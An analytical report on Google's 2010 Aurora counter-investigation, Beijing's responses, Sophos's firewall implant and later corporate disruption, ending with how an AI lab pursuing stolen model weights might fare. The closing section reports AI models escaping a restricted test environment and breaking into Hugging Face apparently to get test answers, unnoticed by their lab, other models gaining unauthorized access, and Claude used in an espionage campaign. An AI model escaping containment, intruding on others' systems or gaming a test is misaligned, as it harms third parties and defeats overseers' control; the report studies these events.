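#### The complaint that Google had not reported the attack

Zhou Yonglin, deputy chief of operations at China's computer emergency response team, complained to Xinhua that Google had not contacted the team, which had hoped to learn the details and help if necessary (Associated Press, 2010). He added that more than 16 percent of the malware attacks his team had logged the previous year came from computers in the United States.

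In March, Miao Wei, a vice minister of industry, said Google had never filed a report with his ministry or sought negotiations. If Google had evidence, he said, the government would welcome it and severely punish the offenders. His remarks appear in OpenNet Initiative's *China to punish hackers, says no Google complaint* (2010).

Miao's remark about negotiations is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Qin had spoken in February of "smooth communication" with internet companies, and Google later referred to its discussions with the Chinese government. Miao may have been speaking only for his own ministry, since Google had often dealt with the State Council Information Office.

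Google had a good reason to keep its evidence from the Chinese authorities while it was investigating, because it suspected that some of them were behind the attack. Secrecy mattered less after its announcement. A short report to the emergency response team, leaving out sensitive details, would have done Google little harm. Without one, Chinese officials could easily reply that Google had accused their country without giving them anything to investigate.

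#### Google as an instrument of US policy

On the day of Clinton's speech, several party-controlled newspapers said Google's threat to leave China was a US government conspiracy and the company was the government's tool, according to Global Issues' *U.S.: Clinton Criticises China over Internet Censorship* (2010). The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, later pointed out that Google's announcement and the speech had come close together. An embassy contact offered further grounds for suspicion, including a January 7 dinner that Clinton had hosted for technology executives, among them Google's.

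Google had briefed Clinton and, according to another leaked cable, had asked the US government in 2009 to intervene with China on its behalf. This shows that Google wanted Washington's help, but it is poor evidence that Washington planned Google's decision. If Washington had planned it, the White House would presumably have been better prepared. Google also had its own reasons for the decision, having argued with Chinese censors for years.

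The charge of collusion also seems to have been a tactic. *Google Update* (2010), a January 26 cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing, reports a contact's view that the government's immediate strategy seemed to be to appeal to nationalism by accusing Google and Washington of jointly forcing "Western values" on China. He thought a demand for uncensored search results was very difficult for the censors to present as an attack on China. He said the dispute had made Google seem "like the forbidden fruit" and its Chinese rival Baidu look like a boring state-owned company.

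### The National Security Agency

In early February, news emerged that the National Security Agency (NSA) was helping Google analyze the attack. Schneier mentioned it on his blog on February 8. Harris later reported that Google had agreed to give the NSA information about its network traffic in return for intelligence about foreign hackers.

The NSA helps defend American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so Google's cooperation with it could look like either a sensible request for expert help or an alliance between a search company and a spy agency. In the comments under Schneier's post, one reader liked the "alignment" because it would show China that the United States was starting to back its own companies. Another assumed the government already had back doors throughout the country's phone and internet systems.

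Chinese suspicion of Google predated this news. In late January a technology industry consultant told the embassy that China had noticed how far the NSA and the Pentagon dominated American cyberspace policy. The consultant said Google's actions would strengthen the fear among some Chinese officials and military leaders that the United States would one day attack all of China's critical infrastructure. Party newspapers were also calling Google a tool of Washington about two weeks before Schneier's post.

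The cooperation probably made these suspicions harder to dispel, but there is little sign that Beijing made much use of it. The Reuters account of Qin's February 23 briefing does not mention the NSA, although he was attacking Google's credibility. Anyone who wanted to present the server entry as an American state operation could also have used the news, though this would have been misleading if, as The New York Times reported, Google entered the server before it alerted the government.

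### The move to Hong Kong

According to *Google to shut China search engine* (Waters and Hille, 2010), Google was "99.9 per cent" certain by March 12 to close its Chinese search engine. It had drawn up detailed plans after talks with the authorities over censorship. Ten days later it stopped filtering results and began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its site in Hong Kong, which is part of China but had its own legal system and did not require Google to censor.

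Google called the arrangement "entirely legal". It wrote that the Chinese government had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. It also stressed that executives in the United States had made all the decisions and that nobody should hold its employees in China responsible. Google evidently thought those employees might be at risk.

The redirect ended Google's own censorship but could not give mainland users an uncensored internet. China could still block particular searches, or the whole Hong Kong site, with the filters it uses against foreign websites.

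The Chinese authorities seem to have known about Google's announcement in advance. Two hours before it, the propaganda department told Chinese media not to report on Google, according to China Digital Times' *Google Stops Censoring in China* (2010). About two hours after the announcement, a State Council Information Office official said that Google had broken a written promise, made when it entered the Chinese market, to filter its results. The official called Google "totally wrong" to stop censoring and to blame China for the alleged hacking, according to Xinhua's *China says Google breaks promise, totally wrong to stop censoring* (2010).

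The Foreign Ministry was calmer. CNN (2010) reported that Qin called the move "an individual action taken by one company" and saw no reason for it to affect relations with the United States unless somebody politicized it. The same day, according to RFE/RL, he announced that Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner would hold high-level talks with China in late May.

Google still needed a Chinese license to operate Google.cn, and automatically redirecting visitors to its Hong Kong site put that license at risk. At the end of June the company replaced the redirect with a link that visitors had to click. A reader who commented on Google's June 29 blog post, *An update on China* (2010), thought this could be seen as a capitulation, because Google would no longer censor itself but would let Chinese regulators do it.

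Chinese authorities renewed Google's license that summer. Google had changed how it sent users to uncensored results but had not withdrawn its accusation. If Beijing had mainly wanted to punish Google for the accusation, it could simply have refused to renew the license.

### What Beijing protested

| What Google did | What Chinese officials said in public | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the server in Taiwan | Apparently nothing | No known action |
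| Said the attack came from China | They called the charge groundless and complained that Google had not reported the attack | No penalty clearly tied to the accusation |
| Stopped censoring Google.cn | They said Google had broken the law and a written promise, and warned of consequences | Renewed the license only after Google gave up the automatic redirect |

Jiang could not have commented on the reported entry into the server at her January 14 briefing, because The New York Times' article about it quoted that briefing and so came out later. Officials who spoke afterward could have addressed it, but there is no mention of the server in the embassy's record of Ma's January 19 briefing, Xinhua's interview with the industry ministry, or the Reuters account of Qin's February briefing.

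This is surprising, because Beijing could have used the story. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so it could have condemned a foreign company for breaking into a computer there. It could also have cited the incident to support its claim that China was the real victim of hacking.

Beijing may have stayed silent because a protest would have drawn attention to the server, which Google said linked the attacks to the mainland, and invited questions about what Google had found on it. Or Chinese officials may have cared much less about the server than about censorship. A contact quoted in the January 26 cable said that Google had created a major dilemma for the government by challenging its restrictions on internet content, and that the "cyber-security aspect" was not the reason.

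China may have complained privately, and it might have been less quiet about a server in Shanghai. It was willing to protest formally about other issues. In February it made "stern representations" to Washington about Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama and about arms sales to Taiwan, according to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *February 23, 2010 MFA Press Briefing* (2010).

### The claim about the Politburo

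The January 26 cable contained a much stronger accusation than any American official made in public. In it, a "well-placed contact" claimed that the Chinese government had coordinated the intrusions at Google on orders from the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party.

In December 2010, *Cables Discuss Vast Hacking by a China That Fears the Web* (Glanz and Markoff, 2010) reported the cable's claim that the State Council Information Office had coordinated the hacking. Two Politburo members had supposedly overseen it: Li Changchun, the senior propaganda official, and Zhou Yongkang, the top security official.

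When Glanz and Markoff tracked down the contact, he could not link either man to the hacking. But he said the head of the party's Propaganda Department had coordinated a campaign to pressure Google, and that Li and Zhou had approved several of its steps. The embassy may have confused this campaign against Google's business in China with the intrusion into its network, or the contact may have been more careful when talking to a newspaper.

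Some news sites had already overstated the evidence. In *WikiLeaks, Google, and the Politburo*, Segal, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticized a TechCrunch headline announcing that the cables "confirm" the Politburo's role. He thought the method was plausible but pointed out that the claim rested on one source whose identity and access to information nobody outside the embassy could judge. The contact's later account weakens the claim further. The cable should not count as independent support for Google's accusation.

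The cables are more useful as evidence of the pressure on Google before the intrusion. According to one from May 2009, Li had discovered that he could search in Chinese on Google's main international site, and that searching for his name turned up criticism of him. He reportedly ordered three large state-owned telecommunications companies to stop doing business with Google, and demanded that Google remove Google.cn's link to the international site. This account also came from a single source, but Google itself had complained of growing pressure over access to that site.

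### What Google lost in China

In January 2010 Google had about 35 percent of the Chinese search market and Baidu about 60 percent, according to Fox News' *China Google case should not affect ties with U.S*. By November 2013 Google's share had fallen to 1.7 percent. Estimates differ between measuring firms, but one that put Google at 29 percent during 2010 also showed a large fall, to about 5 percent in October 2012.

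Google's immediate revenue loss was small for a company of its size. Analysts cited by the Associated Press estimated that its annual revenue from China was between $250 million and $600 million, or roughly 1 to 2.5 percent of its $24 billion total. It was unclear how much of that came from Google.cn. Google also postponed the launch of two mobile phones in China, made by Motorola and Samsung.

Investors were more worried about the growth Google was giving up. Between January 12 and March 22, Google's shares fell about 5 percent, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose about 5 percent and Baidu's American shares rose about 50 percent.

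The dispute over censorship probably caused most of the fall in Google's market share. Google chose to stop running a filtered search engine on the mainland, which left its users relying on a Hong Kong site that Chinese filters could interrupt. At the end of March, Google searches failed throughout the mainland for about a day, and observers disagreed about whether the authorities had intended this. China did not block most of Google's services until 2014, when the company had already lost nearly all of its share.

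In the ten weeks between the announcement and the redirect, Google had publicly accused hackers in China but was still censoring its results, and the authorities let Google.cn continue to operate. This period is the closest thing to a test of how much the accusation alone would have hurt Google, but it is too short to show that the accusation was harmless. Officials may have been waiting to see what Google would do, and the accusation may have made them less willing to compromise later. But the pressure that Li reportedly applied in 2009 suggests that Google would have had trouble in China even if it had never discovered the intruders.

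These losses mostly show what a company risked by defying Chinese censorship while doing business in China, so they are a poor guide to the risks of entering an intruder's server, or even of accusing a state of hacking. The Chinese authorities seem to have been satisfied with the outcome. The contact Glanz and Markoff interviewed said that many officials used to worry that the web could not be controlled, but concluded after the Google dispute and other new restrictions that it was "fundamentally controllable".

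## What attackers and companies did afterwards

If Google hoped to stop the people behind Aurora, it probably failed. In *The Elderwood Project*, a 2012 study for the security firm Symantec, O'Gorman and McDonald described a group that had attacked Google in 2009 and continued its attacks afterwards. They named it "Elderwood" after a word in the attackers' code. They counted eight zero-day flaws that the group had exploited: the Internet Explorer flaw used against Google, three more in 2011 and four in 2012. Such flaws are scarce, and Symantec knew of only about eight serious ones that anyone had exploited in all of 2011.

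The group's main targets were manufacturers that supply the defense industry, followed by human rights organizations. SecurityWeek reported that Symantec counted more than 1,000 targets in all. At Google, the intruders had sent links to chosen employees, but by 2012 they were increasingly using "watering hole" attacks, in which they planted an exploit on a website that the intended victims were likely to visit. They compromised Amnesty International's Hong Kong website in 2011 and again in 2012.

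Google's disclosure may not explain the attackers' shift to watering holes. Eric Chien of Symantec's response team suggested that older techniques might no longer be working, but he called the reason an open question, according to a news story reposted by Vulners. Watering holes also let attackers infect many people through one hacked website and use its visitor logs to pick out the interesting ones.

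The evidence that this was the same group is weaker than the name "Elderwood" suggests. The 2012 attacks shared many features with each other, including control servers and a reusable Flash file. O'Gorman and McDonald's specific link to Aurora was that its malware disguised its code in the same way. They had not conclusively connected the 2012 exploits to those of 2011 either. *Elderwood and the Department of Labor Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2013) described Elderwood as a set of tools made "by or for" the Aurora group, so the tools may have come from a supplier with several customers. It also found that two exploits shared code because their developers had copied it from examples on the internet.

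Recorded Future's *Hunting Hidden Lynx* traced a descendant of the Aurora malware to campaigns that researchers knew by other names. Symantec found the Elderwood tools still supplying new zero-days in 2014 (Paganini, *Elderwood Platform is still providing Zero-Day exploits*, 2014). The tools stayed in use for at least four years after Google's announcement, and the people who used them probably stayed active too.

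### The Gmail accounts in 2011

Attacks on activists' email also continued. In June 2011, Google's *Ensuring your information is safe online* described a campaign that had collected the passwords of hundreds of Gmail users, probably through phishing. The victims included senior US officials, Chinese political activists, journalists, military personnel and officials in several Asian countries, mainly South Korea. The attackers apparently changed the accounts' forwarding settings to keep reading the mail.

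The 2011 attacks on Gmail were not thought to be tied to Aurora, according to *Google says Chinese hackers broke into Gmail* (Liedtke, 2011). Google wrote that the campaign appeared to come from Jinan, the city in eastern China where Lanxiang, one of the two schools to which investigators had traced Aurora, is located. Jinan has several million people, so the shared location is weak evidence of a connection.

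Google found the campaign through its own security systems, user reports and an outside researcher's report. It then secured the accounts, told the victims and the relevant governments, and published what it knew. It also gave its evidence to the FBI, according to eWeek's *Google's Big Trouble in China Over Gmail Hacks*. This resembled its response in January 2010, except that nobody has suggested Google entered someone else's computer this time.

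The 2011 post also gives a rare example of a measure with a visible effect. Google reported that two-step verification, which asks for a code from a phone as well as a password, had protected the accounts of the targeted users who had turned it on.

### The companies that stayed quiet

Most of the 33 or more companies that Google reportedly saw on the server do not seem to have identified themselves after Google's announcement. Adobe and Rackspace acknowledged their involvement, but Morgan Stanley's name came out only in what Paganini called "later rumors".

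Google's warning didn't persuade many of the companies that received it to disclose a breach publicly, as Google had. Some may not have been breached. Others had reasons to keep quiet, since admitting a breach can alarm customers and shareholders, and few American laws at that time required companies to disclose stolen source code. The warning may still have helped these companies clean up their systems privately.

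### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Several events in January 2010 could have forced the intruders to change their tools, so it is hard to credit Google's entry into the server in particular. The control servers went offline before Google announced the intrusion. After the announcement, McAfee published details of the malware, Microsoft fixed the browser flaw, and the other victims began searching their networks. The effect of the server entry would also have to be separated from that of the announcement itself.

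The evidence from the following years is also hard to interpret. In 2013 Mandiant published a report tying a hacking group to a Chinese military unit, and in 2014 the United States charged members of that unit. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to hack for business secrets for commercial gain. Reported intrusions at private companies fell around that time, but China was also reorganizing its hacking units. Researchers can count only the attacks they notice, so the drop may mean that attackers got better at hiding.

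Exposure may not deter Chinese groups at all. Uren (2025), in *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife*, observed that they now often entrench themselves after being discovered, as they did in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021 and Barracuda's email security devices in 2023. He thought China could accept the diplomatic trouble as a routine consequence of hacking.

### Sophos and the firewalls in Chengdu

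The closest successor to Google's counter-investigation came from Sophos, a British security company that sells firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a network and the internet. In April 2020, attackers used a zero-day flaw to infect about 81,000 Sophos firewalls. Sophos spent the next few years tracking several groups based in China and disclosed the operation in October 2024.

Sophos started with data that its products were already sending back to it. Its *Pacific Rim timeline* (2024) describes an automatic update that repaired the firewalls and made them report more about their activity. Sophos compared these reports with trial registrations and visits to its website. One firewall in the Chinese city of Chengdu stood out because somebody had been testing pieces of the attack on it since February. Its user went by "gbigmao", and Sophos concluded with medium confidence that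 the device belonged to a local company, Sichuan Silence.

Sophos then wrote an implant, a program that could copy files and logs from a firewall without the user noticing. It first used the implant on July 9, 2020, after consulting its lawyers, and saw little more than an attacker writing a simple script. On July 27 it put the implant on a group of gbigmao's devices and found an unknown exploit under development. Three days later it released a fix, along with fixes for unrelated minor bugs so that the attackers would not see what it had found. The exploit had already reached two customers, a law firm and an IT services company.

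Sophos's later finds included malware for Apple computers and phones, and a "bootkit", which hides in the firmware that starts a device. The company has never seen the bootkit used against a customer. According to Sophos's *Hunter versus spy* (2024), the tracking program pre-empted several attacks.

#### The license agreement

Sophos relied partly on its software license agreement. Its security chief, Ross McKerchar, said the agreement was "certainly part of" getting the lawyers' approval (Uren, 2024, *Sophos' Five-Year-Long Cyber Knife Fight With Chinese APTs*). In 2026 a former leader of the company's security team told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the agreement clearly allowed Sophos to protect the firewalls and gather intelligence. He said Sophos had put the implant only on devices in China, where it did not sell firewalls, and never on a properly licensed one. The staff had debated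 the ethics for hours.

These safeguards made it unlikely that Sophos would spy on an ordinary customer. They also weakened the contract argument, because a user without a proper license may not have accepted its terms, although people who registered for a trial presumably had. No court seems to have tested the argument, so Uren went too far in writing that Sophos had shown that "legal hacking back is already here".

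The phrase "its own products" also raises a problem. Sophos wrote the software, but the attackers had the machines, some of them probably bought secondhand. The implant recorded the network addresses of nearby equipment, including other manufacturers' devices, and the team could even tell that one of the attackers was looking for an apartment. It is hard to see how a firewall's license could cover all of that.

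Sophos's approach also left some customers exposed for longer. The former team leader said that the company sometimes waited for the first sign that attackers were using an exploit before fixing the flaw, since constant early fixes would have alerted them. By waiting, Sophos avoided the mistake of showing intruders what it knew, for which Michael Cloppert had criticized Google.

#### Two days for a warrant

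The most useful comparison with 2010 is how Sophos dealt with the server in the Netherlands that controlled the April 2020 malware. Sophos asked the Dutch cybersecurity center for help, and the center passed the request to the police, who applied for a warrant. Two days after Sophos contacted the center, the police had the warrant and the server was offline.

According to the podcast, Sophos could report a crime because some of its Dutch customers were among the victims. The police would not hand over a copy of the server, which was evidence, but they let Sophos study it with them over a shared screen. Sophos saw the attackers' scripts and the data they had taken, much the same kind of material that Google reportedly found in Taiwan.

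Google could have waited two days. The comparison with the Dutch case isn't quite fair, because the Dutch police had a specialized unit and ten more years of experience with such cases, and Google could not know how quickly Taiwan would act or whether the intruders would hear of the request. Still, the Dutch case weakens the claim that a victim must enter a foreign server itself because the police are too slow.

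Sophos also worked with the authorities for much longer than Google had before its announcement. McKerchar said the company was in contact with law enforcement at the time and that the British and American cyber agencies had been "incredibly supportive". Sophos's acknowledgments name the FBI, the National Security Agency, and agencies in France, India and the Netherlands.

#### What the attackers did next

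The attackers returned on June 17, 2020, 56 days after the first wave began. Sophos had cut off the earlier malware by taking over the internet domains it contacted. The new malware contacted nothing and waited for someone to connect to it. The attackers may have planned this change before the takeover, even though it looks like a direct response. According to the company's own timeline, a version of the new malware was on an attacker's device on April 9, about two weeks before Sophos responded to anything. Sophos still presented the change as a sign of the attackers' agility, which suggests that even a company able to observe attackers' devices can misjudge whether they are reacting to it.

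A better example came in February 2021, when attackers tampered with the reports that infected firewalls sent to Sophos, which the company had expanded only the previous April. From 2021 the attackers also moved from mass infections to selected targets, mostly in Asia, such as government agencies and military organizations. McKerchar believed Sophos had greatly reduced the harm to its customers. That is plausible, but spies might have narrowed their attacks anyway once they had learned which firewalls protected interesting networks.

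In *From the frontlines*, McKerchar set a goal of raising the attackers' costs by making their tools useless, a more modest aim than stopping them. He wrote that the entities Sophos held responsible were "still very much active".

In December 2024, American prosecutors unsealed charges accusing Guan Tianfeng, an employee of Sichuan Silence, of helping to develop and deploy the April 2020 malware. Cyber Daily quoted McKerchar identifying him as gbigmao. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *China-Based Hacker Charged for Conspiring to Develop and Deploy Malware*, praised Sophos's quick response and mentioned its tracking operation, but did not say whether the implant had supplied any evidence. The Treasury sanctioned Guan and his employer, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information. Guan was believed to be in China, where an American court cannot easily reach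 him.

Beijing replied the next day. AFP's *US offers $10m for Chinese hacker* (2024) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and discredit China" and promised measures to protect Chinese companies and citizens. AFP did not report any complaint about the implant, although Sophos had described it publicly six weeks earlier. Chinese officials seem not to have complained about Google's entry into the server either.

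### Google's disruption unit

In 2025 Google announced a unit that would look for chances to break up hacking campaigns before they did more damage. Sandra Joyce, who runs the company's threat intelligence group, said it wanted "legal and ethical disruption". Because she was speaking at a conference about hacking back, some listeners expected bolder action than Google has since shown.

The unit's first known target was IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. These networks route their customers' traffic through ordinary people's home devices, so an attack appears to come from a household. In 2026, Google took down dozens of IPIDEA's domains with a court's authorization and shared its technical findings with the police and other companies, according to Raghavan and colleagues. Google had already used court-backed takedowns against two other networks, in 2021 and 2025, and Microsoft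 had pioneered them in 2010, the year Google announced the Aurora intrusion.

In February 2026, Google shut down the cloud projects and accounts of a suspected Chinese espionage group it calls UNC2814. The group had broken into at least 53 organizations in 42 countries and possibly had access in 22 more, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts Chinese-linked hackers that attacked 53 groups globally*. The group controlled some of its operations through Google Sheets because traffic to Google looks normal on almost any network.

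Google and its unnamed partners also disabled other internet infrastructure that the group was using. Reuters did not say what authority they had to do this. The partners may have owned some of the infrastructure, or a domain registrar may have cooperated.

| Action | Whose system it was | Basis for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Google enters a server in Taiwan, 2009–10 | Probably an unwitting third party's | None known |
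| Google stops the Gmail phishing, 2011 | Google's own | Control of its own service |
| Dutch police seize a server for Sophos, 2020 | A hosting company's | A warrant |
| Sophos installs its implant, from 2020 | Sophos software on the attackers' machines | The license agreement, among other things |
| Google takes down IPIDEA's domains, 2026 | Domains belonging to the network's operators | A court's authorization |
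| Google removes UNC2814's accounts, 2026 | Google's own, plus some outside infrastructure | Control of its own services; unexplained for the rest |

Most of what Google did openly in 2010 has become ordinary practice. Large technology companies now publish accusations against foreign hackers, warn the victims and give evidence to governments. Entering a server used by attackers has not become common, at least in public, and companies that describe their operations are careful to mention a court, a contract or their ownership of the service.

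Uren wanted policymakers to encourage more companies to do what Sophos did. He argued that a company acting only against abuse of its own products has a reassuringly narrow target, and that Google could rewrite its terms of service to allow more aggressive measures. This makes sense for a firewall maker, but Google's target would be much broader because its products include the Chrome browser and the software on billions of Android phones. Users might reasonably object to terms that let Google install a hidden program on a phone it considered suspicious.

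### Does the unit invite retaliation?

Emilio Iasiello, a former intelligence analyst, thinks Google's unit will encourage other countries to let their own companies attack American ones. In OODA Loop's *The Perils of Precedent*, he points to Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment and that many people attribute to the United States and Israel. After it, other states carried out more aggressive operations. He expects adversaries to see the unit as an arm of the US government, whatever Google says, and he expects large companies to suffer most of the retaliation.

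His examples are of governments copying other governments, and it is unclear whether they needed a precedent to do so. His prediction about companies has the same problem. He mentions three Chinese firms that American and allied agencies accused of supporting Salt Typhoon, a huge campaign against telephone networks, but those firms evidently didn't need a precedent from Google. He also concedes that Google has never said it will hack back, and a court-approved takedown gives a foreign company little excuse for breaking into an American one.

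Attackers can retaliate even against a lawful operation. When the FBI moved against a network of hijacked devices run by another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic. They gave up once they realized whom they were attacking. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a private company would not have that protection.

So far, China's known response to Google's unit has been verbal. After the action against UNC2814, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposed hacking and rejected attempts to use the issue to "smear or slander" it. But Google had already lost most of its Chinese business, and Sophos did not sell its firewalls in China, so Beijing had less to take from either of them than from a company that still depended on Chinese customers.

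## How an AI lab tracing stolen model weights would be received

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. Their most valuable property is their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model, given enough hardware. As of December 2026, there seems to have been no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier lab's weights, and no lab appears to have published a policy on how far it would pursue a thief. But labs have publicly accused Chinese groups of other wrongdoing, and the replies from Beijing and Washington are the closest evidence of how the two governments would react to a pursuit.

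### What Beijing and Washington made of the labs' accusations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that somebody was using its coding tool to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Over ten days Anthropic banned the group's accounts, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Google had responded in much the same way in January 2010, but it said only that the attack came from China and did not blame the state.

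Anthropic published little evidence for its claim that Chinese hackers had used its AI in an online attack. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, the company did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or which organizations they had targeted.

Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian answered a question about the accusation at his briefing the next day. He said that he was not familiar with the specifics, that such accusations were groundless, and that China rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He made no threats, and he had been much harsher earlier in the briefing about a $330 million American arms sale to Taiwan, which he called a gross violation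 of the one-China principle.

The accusations of 2026 were about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This time it outlined how it had identified them. It compared IP addresses and data about the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same behavior on their platforms. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models that month, according to The Next Web.

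The US government took up these accusations much more readily than it had Google's. On April 22 a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for extracting American models and authorize sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation a day later. In it, the government promised to share intelligence about such campaigns with American AI companies, The Next Web reported. The State Department cabled diplomats around the world, asking them to raise the matter with their foreign counterparts, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

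All this happened within weeks of a planned trip by President Trump to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted. The Obama administration's other business with China had been a reason for caution in 2010, but the 2026 accusations do not seem to have harmed diplomacy much, since Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

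In a joint advisory in September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA judged that distillation formed "the core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The agencies wrote that the companies were acting "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). This is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed the companies. Even three government agencies stopped short of accusing the Chinese state, roughly as Google had in 2010.

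Beijing's replies became tougher as Washington moved towards sanctions. In April the Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In July Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3, and American officials threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry answered that China would take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed its interests. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, translated the full reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After the September advisory the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

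Both threats were conditional on the US government acting against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry's response to the advisory itself was mild. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and that the two countries should cooperate, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Similarly, in 2010 Beijing denied the hacking but reserved its warnings for Google's refusal to censor, so an accusation alone seems to have few consequences for the accuser.

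China's Commerce Ministry responded to the distillation charge by denying that Chinese companies depended on distillation and arguing that everyone did it, including American companies that had distilled Chinese models. It called distillation a normal technical and commercial issue, which no government would say about breaking into a company and copying its files. If a lab accused China of stealing weights, Beijing would probably deny it outright and ask for proof, as it did with Google and with Anthropic's espionage report.

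These cases are much less informative about how Beijing would react if a lab entered someone else's server. The hackers and the distillers both had to use Claude, so they left records on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, and it has not described entering anyone else's computer in either investigation. A thief who has the weights can run the model elsewhere, so the lab's records would end where the files left its network, giving it a much stronger motive to look inside someone else's server.

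### Weights and source code

Like an AI lab whose weights are stolen, Google could not get its source code back, but it could limit what the thieves did with it by changing its password system. A lab cannot change a stolen copy of its model, which keeps working whatever the lab does to the original. A thief with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Deleting the stolen weights from one server would achieve little unless that server held the only copy. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. By the time a lab has noticed the theft, found the server and broken in, the thief has usually had time to make another copy. Breaking in could therefore produce evidence, but it would seldom recover the weights.

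An AI lab might have better evidence than Google had. Suppose a foreign company releases a model that behaves suspiciously like the lab's. The company could have stolen the weights or distilled the lab's model by asking it millions of questions, and the outputs alone may not show which. Comparing the two models' weights could, because a match would be nearly conclusive proof of copying. A match would not show who ordered the theft, however, so the lab might be no better able to attribute it than Google's engineers were with the server in Taiwan.

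Using stolen weights also takes more hardware than using stolen source code. A laptop is enough to read code, but running a frontier model takes at least several high-end AI chips, and serving it to many customers takes far more. A thief who rents those chips leaves a contract and payment records with the company that owns them, so investigators have someone to ask. A government or a large company could avoid this by using its own chips.

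Stolen models also go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A thief who wants the best model will probably try to steal the next one, so the lab may gain more from finding out how the thief got in than from tracing the old copy. It can investigate the break-in largely on its own network.

### Less business in China, closer ties to Washington

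A lab like Anthropic would risk less by accusing China than Google did. Google had a large search business there to lose, while Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, for what it describes as national security reasons, and so has no license for Beijing to revoke. Beijing could still bar the lab's staff from the country or put pressure on its suppliers and investors, and some labs belong to companies with wider interests in China.

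That makes it easier to accuse someone, but it doesn't make entering the server any safer. The server's owner and the country where it is located would still have the same complaint.

Because AI labs now have closer ties to the US government, a lab can expect intelligence from Washington that might identify the thief without the lab having to enter a server. But those ties also make it easier for Beijing to treat whatever the lab does as an American state operation. In early 2026 there were reports that the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies to search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses, using automated tools. Asked about the reports, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower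 Cyberattacks*, 2026). In 2010, Party newspapers called Google a tool of Washington on much weaker evidence.

The administration's new program for private cyber operations could blur the line further if a lab joined it or hired a company that had. But the program targets criminal groups, so it would not obviously help a lab that believed a state had stolen its weights. Within a day of the program's announcement, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. A stolen model raises both problems, because a criminal gang might steal the weights and sell them to a government.

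### Agents that work faster than their supervisors

In December 2009, people at Google apparently made the decision to enter the server. A lab today might give much of the search to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They would be good at it. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyze the data from its espionage investigation. Delegating the search becomes a problem when it leads an agent to someone else's computer.

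That case shows how little human attention such work can involve. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The operators did at least review each serious escalation before it happened. A lab could do the same, but its reviewer would have a few minutes to decide whether a server in another country belonged to the thief, an innocent company or a hospital.

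In July 2026, OpenAI's models entered outside systems without human approval. During a test of their hacking ability, they escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. They used a third company's customer as a base for the intrusion. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of two or three a minute.

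OpenAI reportedly did not realize what had happened until after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had failed to notice the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI was not the only lab with this problem. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests.

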